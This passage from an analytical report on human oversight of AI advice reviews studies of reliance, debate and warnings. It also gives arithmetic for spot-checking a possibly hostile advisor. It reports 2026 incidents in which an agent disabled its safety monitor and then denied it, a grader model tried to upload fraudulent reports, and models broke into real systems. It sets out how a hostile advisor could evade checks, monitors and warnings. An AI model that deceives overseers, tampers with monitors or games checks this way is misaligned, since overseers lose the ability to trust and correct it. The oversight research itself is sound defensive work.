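In the main experiment, 106 freelancers each answered 48 such questions over several weeks. They saw GPT-4's answer, knew that it was right "most of the time, but not all of the time", and then spent about 20 minutes per question researching online. Half of them also received GPT-4's suggestions about what to look up. The freelancers were right 73% of the time with the suggestions and 74% without, while copying GPT-4's answers would have scored 75%.

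After their research, people were more confident in the model's answer even when it was wrong. Several explained that they had found nothing to contradict it. Finding nothing is weak evidence when someone doesn't know where to look, and on the questions the model got wrong, experts judged only 39% of its suggestions likely to lead a beginner towards the right answer. An overseer who checks a hostile system's advice by following that system's leads should expect the leads to be even worse.

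Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people talking to a language model had outperformed both the model and people working alone. On factual questions, those who talked to the model least did best. This suggests that they gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise deferred to the model. This is sensible with an honest model, but it gives overseers no protection against a dishonest one on questions they can't answer themselves.

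### Debates between AI systems

In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a judge decides which answer is right. Researchers hope that lies are harder to defend than to expose. They usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single system argues for an assigned answer that is wrong about half the time.

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, 2025) recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half sceptical of them. Participants judged factual claims about the disease before and after questioning either two debaters or one consultant, all versions of GPT-4o with access to relevant sources. Debate raised accuracy from 63% to 70%, while consultancy left it at about 60%. Participants with mainstream views switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 9% of debates and 23% of consultancies.

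The average for consultancy combines two very different results. According to Rahman and colleagues' figures, people ended up right about 84% of the time when the consultant argued for the right answer and 37% of the time when it argued for the wrong one. Debate, which left people right 70% of the time, therefore beats a single advisor only if the advisor has more than about a 30% chance of arguing for the wrong answer. This assumes that people would react to each argument the same way if wrong ones were rarer. An overseer who thinks her system is 95% likely to be right could easily make worse decisions on average by using debate, though she might still want it when a single mistake would be disastrous.

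Recchia and colleagues raise a related objection. A system in ordinary use chooses which answer to give, so a fair test compares an oversight method with simply reading the system's answer. They knew of no published test with human judges and a leading AI model in which any oversight method had done better than simply reading the answer.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports the most recent results. Across five experiments, 507 people judged claims about little-known developments in science and technology, such as supersonic aircraft. About half held a mistaken belief about the general topic. Each person saw one discussion, with Claude Opus 4.5 as the debater or consultant. Debate raised accuracy from 41% to 58%, and consultancy changed it from 51% to 49%.

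The improvement is encouraging, but the debate group started out worse than chance, so its accuracy would have risen to about 50% even if the debates had only led everyone to guess. With only about 90 people in the group, the final 58% isn't clearly better than guessing, or than the 49% for consultancy.

Combining several judges' answers looked more promising. When Carro and colleagues grouped people's answers and weighted each vote by confidence, accuracy rose from 46% before the debates to 65% after them. Letting people discuss a debate did not improve their accuracy, which was 63% before the discussion and 62% after it.

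The results were less consistent when other AI models judged the debates. GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance. Carro and colleagues also had panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discuss the debates after giving some of them false background beliefs. A copy that alone had the right answer gave it up 26% of the time, but a copy that alone had the wrong answer corrected it only 18% of the time. On panels of different models, these figures were 19% and 26%. The reversal was clearer on panels of seven, which fits the idea that a panel's members should not share the same faults.

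In both sets of human experiments, the researchers assigned the sides, so one debater always argued for the right answer. The two debaters were copies of the same model. If that model were hostile, the copy assigned to the right answer could lose the debate on purpose.

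## Tests of displays, warnings and checks that might help the judge

Debates and panels need several AI systems. A simpler approach is to keep one advisor and either change what the judge sees beside its advice or check some of the advice. When most of the advice is right, such aids can raise her accuracy just by making her follow more of it, without making her better at telling right advice from wrong. Following more advice would also make her easier for a hostile advisor to mislead.

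### More agreement without better judgement

Mishra and colleagues asked 240 people whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable or too high. An AI system judged each car from its photographs and specifications, and was right about 75% of the cars. One group saw only the system's answer. Another also saw its separate conclusions from the photographs and from the specifications, with a written explanation of each. Appropriate reliance, which in this study means making the right final decision, was 61.8% in the first group and 66.9% in the second.

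The researchers then sorted every decision into four outcomes.

| Outcome | Answer only | Fullest display |
|---|---|---|
| Followed correct advice | 50.8% | 58.0% |
| Rejected correct advice | 24.2% | 17.0% |
| Followed wrong advice | 14.1% | 16.1% |
| Rejected wrong advice | 10.9% | 8.9% |

The first and last rows show the right decisions. With the fullest display, people followed 77% of the correct advice instead of 68%, but also 65% of the wrong advice instead of 56%. The two rates rose by nearly the same amount, and d′ barely changed, from 0.31 to 0.38. Accuracy improved because three-quarters of the advice was correct. If less than about 47% of it had been correct, the same change in behaviour would have made people less accurate. Someone who followed all the advice would have scored 75%, better than either group.

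Most of the change came from cars on which the two separate conclusions agreed. Showing people this agreement made them reject less of the wrong advice (25%, down from 37.5%), even though the researchers had chosen the cars so that the system was no more accurate when its conclusions agreed. Showing disagreement made no difference. The system in this study made only honest errors, but a hostile one could make its conclusions agree whenever it lied.

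### Explanations

Explanations alone had a similar effect in the same experiment. With explanations, people followed 75% of correct advice, compared with 70% without, but they became no better at rejecting wrong advice. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) looked at 16 groups of people from earlier studies who had seen explanations and found no consistent improvement in discrimination.

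*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) is one clear exception. It gave 80 students ten logic questions from the American law school entrance exam, along with ChatGPT's answers, six of which were right.

| Shown with the AI's answer | Followed right answers | Corrected wrong answers | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
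| Probability of each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Explanation by an expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Explanation by the AI | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

Students who read the AI's own explanations followed more of its right answers and corrected more of its wrong ones, so their discrimination improved. They were the only group to beat the 60% they would have scored by copying the AI. Each group had only 20 students, but the difference in accuracy was large.

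The same kind of aid didn't help with picture puzzles, in which 100 other students had to find the missing piece of a pattern. Those who read AI-written explanations corrected only 16% of wrong answers, the lowest rate of any group, though the differences between groups could be due to chance. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a written argument is easier to compare with a question that is also a written argument. The two experiments also used different AI models, so the type of question may not be the only reason their results differed.

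All these systems were meant to give correct answers. When an honest system explains a wrong answer, the reader may be able to find the faulty step in the explanation. A hostile system would write the explanation to hide that step. Fan and colleagues' experiment is closer to the hostile case because it used deliberately convincing explanations for wrong answers, and explanations were little help in that experiment.

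### Showing the advice in stages

Cohen and colleagues also separated the effect of an AI's answer from the effect of its explanation. In their first study, 27 students solved a picture puzzle, then saw the AI's answer, and then saw either a written explanation or a heat map of the parts of the picture that had most influenced the AI. They could change their own answer at each stage. Seeing the AI's answer raised their accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8% but hardly changed their confidence. The explanation then raised their confidence from 3.61 to 3.81 out of 5 without improving their accuracy, which was 48.8% afterwards.

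The study had no group that saw everything at once, so it can't show whether staging protects anyone. Staging might still help an overseer notice what changed her mind. If her confidence jumps after the explanation but she has verified nothing in it, she has reason to distrust the jump. The errors in this study were also honest ones, and a hostile advisor could defeat this check with an explanation that seems to offer new facts.

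### Evidence the judge can look up

An explanation may be more useful if it points to something outside itself. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) studied 23 experienced quiz players in 24 matches. On some questions, each team agreed on an answer, then saw answers, confidence levels and explanations from two AI systems, and answered again. The teams' first answers were right 43% of the time and their final ones 82%. A perfect choice between the two AI answers would have scored 78%, so the teams got some questions right that both AI systems got wrong.

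Players abandoned wrong answers 12% more often when an explanation cited specific clues from the question. In one match, one system agreed with the players and reported 95% confidence, while another gave a different answer with 80% confidence. A player trusted the second system's citation more because it came from the question itself, and the team switched to that answer, which was right. But citations were not randomly assigned, so the systems that cited clues may have been better in other ways too.

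The players also responded to the appearance of evidence. Quotations were among the best predictors of which explanation they chose, but signs that a system had understood the question better predicted whether it was right. These systems were not designed to mislead, but an adversarial one could quote a real clue and draw a false conclusion from it.

Opening a source takes more effort than reading a quotation, but it can expose mistakes that an explanation repeats. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) describes a first study in which 16 people answered factual questions with ChatGPT. One question asked how many grains of rice would lie on the last square of a Go board if the number doubled on each square. ChatGPT got the size of the board wrong, and a participant who had accepted its answer found the error by checking a source. When ChatGPT was wrong and people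 checked its sources, they reached the right answer seven times but ended up with ChatGPT's wrong answer four times. This result is encouraging, but it rests on very few cases, and the errors were again not deliberate. A hostile system could choose sources that support its lie, so it would be better for the overseer to find her own.

### Answering first

A judge who answers before she sees the advice can compare it with her own answer. In their review, Raees and Papangelis list "cognitive forcing", which can include committing to an answer first, among the aids that improved appropriate reliance. They found no effect for explanations based on examples or features, or for displays of the AI's uncertainty. But most experiments on advice make everyone answer first, so they can't measure the effect of doing so.

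Berger and colleagues studied a stricter version, in which the person deciding never sees the advice. A person and an AI system answer separately. If they agree, that answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person who hasn't seen the AI's answer breaks the tie. They simulated this method with over 41,000 decisions from ten datasets, covering tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting faked videos. In all ten datasets, the method was more accurate than showing people the AI's advice, by about 4.5 percentage points on average. Between 22% and 49% of cases needed the second person.

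The method did better mostly because its final answers followed the AI's more often, and the AI was right 77% of the time. People who saw advice that contradicted them adopted it 34% of the time when it was right and 20% when it was wrong. The second person sided with the AI 71% of the time when it was right and 53% when it was wrong. Both pairs of rates imply almost the same ability to tell right advice from wrong (d′ of 0.43 and 0.48). When the AI was wrong, the method was about 12 points less accurate than ordinary advice. On these figures, it would lose its advantage if the AI were right less than about 53% of the time.

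The data contained no advisor that planned its lies. Such an advisor could lie on questions where people tend to make the same mistake, because the second person never sees cases on which the first person and the AI agree. Answering first also makes a judge sensitive to whether advice agrees with her answer. When one AI system endorsed the quiz players' wrong first answer, they failed to adopt the other system's right answer 64.5% of the time. A flattering advisor could exploit this if it learned the judge's first answer.

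### General and specific warnings

A standing notice that an AI system may be wrong doesn't show which answers are wrong, so it would probably make people more cautious about all of them. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) tested three aids on 400 people, who answered law school questions and estimated the number of beans in a jar before and after seeing advice. One group saw a disclaimer urging them to verify the answer, another saw the uncertain words highlighted, and a third got reasoning without a stated answer. These aids reduced over-reliance, but mostly by reducing reliance in general. The disclaimer improved appropriate reliance on the law school questions but not on the bean estimates. The researchers prepared the wrong advice deliberately but assigned it at random, so the experiment did not simulate a strategic adversary.

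More specific warnings have done little to reduce the influence of a chatbot that really was biased. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng et al., 2026) describes an experiment in which 2,610 people discussed a real personal conflict with a chatbot that the researchers had told to take the user's side. Some saw a banner throughout the conversation warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. A stronger version added that this harms people's relationships. Both banners slightly lowered trust in the chatbot, but neither clearly changed how much people thought they were in the right, or how willing they were to apologise or make amends.

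The timing of a warning may matter more than its wording. In *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026), 150 people planned a trip to Paris and researched a presentation with a chatbot that tried to steer them in 10 of its 28 messages. For example, it praised a hotel that cost more and had worse ratings than the alternative. A second AI system monitored the conversation and, in some groups, showed a warning when it detected manipulation.

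| Aid | Share of steered choices that people accepted |
|---|---|
| None | 71.7% |
| Briefing beforehand | 60.0% |
| Briefing, plus writing an example of manipulation | 59.3% |
| Warning at the time, easy to dismiss | 53.7% |
| Warning at the time, with a compulsory reply | 63.0% |

Only the warning that people could dismiss made a clear difference. With it, 13% chose the worse hotel, compared with 50% of those who had no aid. It didn't make people better at pointing out manipulation, and 80% of all participants never flagged any manipulative message. With 30 people in each group, the study is too small to show that requiring a reply makes a warning worse, but it gives no reason to require one.

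These results cover only choices where the chatbot was steering people, so they don't show whether the warning also made people reject good suggestions. The warning appeared after about 87% of manipulative messages, but also after about 23% of ordinary ones. If only one message in 100 were manipulative, just 4% of warnings would follow manipulative messages, and an overseer would soon learn to dismiss them. A hostile advisor could speed this up by triggering warnings with harmless messages, or could find wording that the detector misses.

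### Random spot checks

The engineer could instead verify some of the advice herself. Redoing a full calculation takes her a month, so if the system makes 120 recommendations a year, she can check 12. She will know almost for certain whether those 12 are right, but she will be no better at judging the other 108. None of the experiments above tested random checks, so the case for them is mainly arithmetic.

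If she verifies a fraction q of the advice, chosen at random, the chance that k lies all escape is

(1 − q)^k

If the judge checks a tenth of the advice (q = 0.1), a single lie has a 90% chance of going uncaught. The chance that ten lies (k = 10) all go uncaught is 0.9^10, or 35%, so she has a 65% chance of catching at least one. To raise that to 95%, she would have to check 26% of the advice.

The formula assumes that she is equally likely to check every recommendation and that the system can't predict which ones she will choose. If it knows that she never checks on Fridays, it can lie then. The formula also assumes that a check always exposes a lie. If she recognises only half the lies she examines, the effective value of q is 0.05, and she has a 60% chance of missing all ten lies. A hostile system could cause this by lying where the truth is hardest to establish, or by corrupting the sensor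 data she uses for the check.

Catching a lie is also different from preventing its harm. If she has to act before the month is up, the check can only tell her afterwards that she was misled. The risk of exposure may still deter the system. Suppose an undetected lie gains it g, and getting caught costs it L. Lying doesn't pay if

q > g / (g + L)

If an advisor would lose nine times as much from being caught as it would gain from a successful lie, the judge can deter lying by checking slightly more than a tenth of the advice. But an advisor that has waited for one large decision before lying may have little left to lose afterwards, so the judge would have to check nearly everything.

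It therefore makes sense to check large decisions more often, and before acting on them. If 5 of every 100 recommendations concern large decisions and she can make ten checks, she could verify all 5 and choose the other 5 checks at random from the remaining 95. The chance that ten lies about small decisions all go undetected then rises from 35% to 58%, which is reasonable if the large decisions could cause most of the damage. She should keep the dividing line secret, or the system can lie about decisions just below it.

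When a check turns up a wrong answer, the engineer needs to find out why it was wrong, because her original formula counts mistakes and lies the same way. Suppose an honest system is wrong 10% of the time, and an equally skilled hostile one lies on a quarter of questions and so is wrong 30% of the time. If she starts out thinking there is a 5% chance that the system is hostile, one wrong answer should raise that to only 14%.

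Now suppose the system's records show that it calculated the right capacity but reported another figure. If that happens in one answer in ten from a hostile system and one in 1,000 from an honest one, perhaps through a software fault, her estimate of the probability that the system is hostile should rise from 5% to 84%. An honest mistake about one kind of line is mainly a reason to doubt advice about similar lines, whereas a lie is a reason to doubt everything the system has a motive to misreport, including advice she has already accepted. If she checks one answer in ten, she will have missed an average of nine lies before she catches the first, so she should review earlier recommendations, starting with those that could do the most harm.

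Checks that find no lie deserve less weight than one that catches a lie, especially if they all concerned small decisions, because a system waiting to lie about a large decision would pass them too. In experiments by Jones and colleagues, right answers confirmed by feedback also seemed to make people easier to mislead afterwards.

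## What AI systems in use show about deception and reliance

The 5% chance of hostility in the engineer's spot checks was an assumption, like every other value of p so far. Outside experiments, an overseer can't set how often an advisor lies and has to estimate it. Developers and outside evaluators published a good deal in 2026 about AI systems that broke rules or misreported what they had done, and those publications are a natural place to look for an estimate.

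### An agent that denied what it did

By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks as well as answer questions. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that most happened in May or June and that OpenAI didn't discover or disclose them until months later. Most of the cases it describes involve actions, such as getting around a website's access controls, rather than advice.

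Two other cases are closer to the engineer's problem. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes an agent that removed a program's connection to a safety monitor and then told the user it hadn't. Anyone who believed the agent would have left the program unmonitored. Models that grade other models are advisors too, since developers act on their verdicts. Forlini mentions one, used by OpenAI, that tried to upload fraudulent reports of what it had found.

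Neither case proves that the system wanted anyone to decide wrongly. OpenAI said that the tampering with monitors might be "benign" over-persistence at the agent's task, but that the company had no satisfying explanation yet. The false denial could have been a mistake about the agent's actions, a habit from training that rewarded work for looking finished, or an attempt to hide something. Forlini quotes the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who argues that a scoring program rewards any cheating it fails to detect, which makes cheating more likely next time.

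An over-persistent system has the most reason to misreport whether it finished a job or broke a rule, but its estimates of line capacity may be accurate. A hostile system might misreport the capacities. Suppose an over-persistent system makes a false denial in one task in 1,000 and a hostile one does so in one task in 100. A single false denial should then raise the estimated probability that a system is hostile from 1% to about 9%. But nobody knows the real rates, and if they were equal, a false denial would not be evidence of hostility.

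### Why counting incidents doesn't give a rate

Calculating a rate of incidents requires knowing how many chances the systems had to misbehave and how many incidents nobody found. Anthropic's searches show how much the number of chances matters. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during tests that were supposed to be simulations. Staff found three by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. In August they found the fourth in transcripts that the scan had missed, then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe.

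Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, in which Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. The institute had given the model a hacking challenge with internet access and without the usual cyber safeguards. OpenAI monitored its staff's use of coding agents for five months. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, about 1,000 conversations out of tens of millions of runs set off moderate alerts, many because staff were trying to provoke the system.

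| Search | Cases | Cases divided by transcripts or runs |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's first scan | 3 | 1 in 47,000 |
| Anthropic's wider scan | 4 | 1 in 120 million |
| UK hacking test | 9 | 1 in 5 |
| OpenAI's moderate alerts | about 1,000 | 1 in tens of thousands |

The rate in the second row is about 2,500 times lower than in the first because Anthropic added a huge number of transcripts, many from work that gave a model little opportunity to break into anything. The models' behaviour hadn't changed. The other two rows cover different models and use different definitions of a case. None of the four rates measures how likely a system is to lie when someone asks it for advice.

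Missed cases are harder to allow for. OpenAI's monitor caught every interaction that employees had separately reported, but employees wouldn't have reported a deception that fooled them. The monitor also raised no alerts at its highest level, which covers behaviour such as coherent scheming. If there were 20 million runs and the monitor would have caught every such case, the true rate is probably below 3 in 20 million. If it would have caught only 1% of them, that limit rises to 3 in 200,000. If a scheming system can hide from the monitor completely, the lack of alerts doesn't put any limit on the rate.

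Published counts also depend on what a company decides to publish. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) describes an episode that OpenAI acknowledged it had not disclosed, in which outside researchers found about 17,000 posts by its agents on a dormant German wiki. The posts could count as one incident or as thousands. OpenAI then set out reporting rules in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, along with six cases. An analyst quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI flags new concerning AI behavior, to track model misalignment regularly* (2026) welcomed the process but noted that it was still internal and voluntary. An increase in published cases after such a change may mean that the company is disclosing more, not that its systems are behaving worse.

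### What a risk report can add

Developers have evidence that incident counts leave out, such as how they trained a model and how it behaved in tests. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) uses this kind of evidence to argue that severe misalignment that pervasively affects a model's behaviour without the company knowing is "very unlikely". It gives four arguments, based on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, the training of the current models and an assessment of their behaviour. An overseer can't treat these as four independent tests and multiply the probabilities, because a model that was good at hiding its goals might pass several of them.

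A system that lies only about the largest decisions would belong in a different category, which Anthropic calls context-dependent misalignment. Anthropic rates the expected harm from unknown cases as low, but acknowledges in the report's limitations that this misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than expected. Models may also recognise tests more often than the company believes. Anthropic raised one of its risk ratings from "very low" to "low", citing recent incidents (SC Media, *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering*, 2026).

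Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which they wrote for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe was indeed low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough, not because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

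The review offers useful criticism, but it isn't a second independent measurement. Jurkovic and colleagues describe it as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, though it made no redactions. Their conclusion is also about catastrophe, and a model too weak to cause one may still be able to mislead an engineer about a transmission line. If the conclusion is reassuring mainly because current models have limited capability, it should become less reassuring as models improve.

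### When a tenfold error matters

Suppose the engineer takes "very unlikely" to mean a probability of 0.1%, while a colleague takes it to mean 1%. If p is that probability, the system's advice on yes-or-no questions is right with probability 0.9 − 0.8p, which is 89.9% at p = 0.1% and 89.2% at p = 1%. Both are well above the 70% she manages alone, so she should follow the system either way. Over 1,000 equally important decisions, the two estimates differ by about seven right answers.

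The formula also works if p is the share of answers that are lies. If 20 of the 1,000 decisions are much larger than the rest and the system lies only on those, one lie in 1,000 answers means that it lies on 5% of the large decisions, and ten lies mean that it lies on half of them.

| Lies among all answers | Lies on large decisions | Advice right on large decisions | Best response to it |
|---|---|---|---|
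| 0.1% | 5% | 86% | Follow it |
| 1% | 50% | 50% | Decide alone |

If a large decision is worth 100 units and a small one is worth 1, she earns on average about 2,600 units by following all the advice at the lower rate of lying, and 1,880 at the higher rate. She earns about 2,090 by deciding everything alone. At the higher rate, she does best by following the system on small decisions and ignoring it on large ones, which earns her about 2,280. Her best response changes at five lies per 1,000 answers, and no count of known incidents is precise enough to show whether a system lies more or less often than that.

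She would learn more by checking ten large decisions, because she should expect one or two wrong answers at the lower rate and five at the higher. This works only if the system has already started lying.

### Deference in real conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of how people respond to AI advice outside the laboratory. It used an automated tool to rate 1.5 million conversations on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer chatbot, for whether they could give users false beliefs and whether users handed over moral judgements or decisions that depended on their own values.

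The most common severe problem was a risk of false beliefs, appearing in fewer than one conversation in 1,000, or under 1,500 in the whole sample. Users showed signs of severe vulnerability in about one conversation in 300. Problems were more common in conversations about relationships and health than in technical ones.

These figures can't be compared with over-reliance rates from experiments. Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for harm, because they usually couldn't see what users believed or did afterwards. They also stress that deference isn't a problem in itself, so their measure wouldn't count someone who accepts correct tax advice without checking it. It might also miss someone who accepts a convincing lie about tax, since a transcript alone may not reveal that the advice was false.

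The logs show habits that would be hard to reproduce in a laboratory. Some users asked for the exact words to send to a romantic partner, appeared to send them unchanged, and came back for the next message, over 50 to 100 exchanges or more. A few later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". Others asked permission for everyday decisions. An adversarial advisor wouldn't need to persuade users who already rely on it this way.

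Users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm. In the experiment by Sabour and colleagues, most people likewise called a manipulative chatbot helpful. The share of rated conversations with this potential for harm also seemed to rise between late 2024 and late 2025, but Sharma and colleagues warn that the kind of person who leaves ratings may have changed.

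It is unclear whether long use makes people easier or harder to mislead. Jones and colleagues point out that most experiments on chatbot persuasion study a single short interaction. Such experiments would underestimate the danger if trust grows with use, and overestimate it if people learn where a system goes wrong. Sharma and colleagues couldn't settle this because privacy rules limited them to studying one conversation at a time.

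### Looking for the wrong answers

To measure discrimination in real use, researchers need to know which advice was wrong. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes a substitute for this knowledge, developed at OpenAI, in which a reasoning model uses users' responses to detect and diagnose a chatbot's failures. An annoyed correction is good evidence of an error, but users only correct errors they notice, and a successful lie leaves them satisfied. Suppose a system gives 90 honest wrong answers and tells 10 lies, and users object to half of the honest mistakes but only one of the lies. The method would find at most 46 errors, and lies would make up about 2% of them instead of 10%.

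Workplace records have a similar gap. A company can easily log whether staff accepted a recommendation, but someone has to check separately whether the recommendation was right. If experts reviewed 500 recommendations and found 25 wrong ones, their estimate of how often staff accept wrong advice would be accurate only to within about 20 percentage points. Studying professionals doesn't solve this by itself. The British doctors who used a cancer risk calculator, for example, were assessing imaginary patients.

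Even when the right answers are known, comparing accepted and rejected advice can mislead, because nobody assigned the advice at random. Suppose half of a company's tasks are easy. On those, an AI system is right 95% of the time and staff accept 90% of its advice. On the hard half, it is right 60% of the time and staff accept 50% of its advice. Within each half, staff accept right and wrong advice equally often. Yet overall they accept about 75% of the right advice and 54% of the wrong advice, so they seem to be quite good at telling the two apart.

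Staff know to be more cautious on hard tasks. This protects them from the system's honest mistakes, which are more common on those tasks, but a hostile system could lie on easy tasks, where staff accept nine in ten answers.

An organisation could get better evidence by inserting wrong recommendations at random among the real ones and blocking any action based on them. It would then know the right answers while staff did their normal work. The planted errors would have to be rare enough that staff didn't start looking for them, and as convincing as the ones a hostile system would choose.
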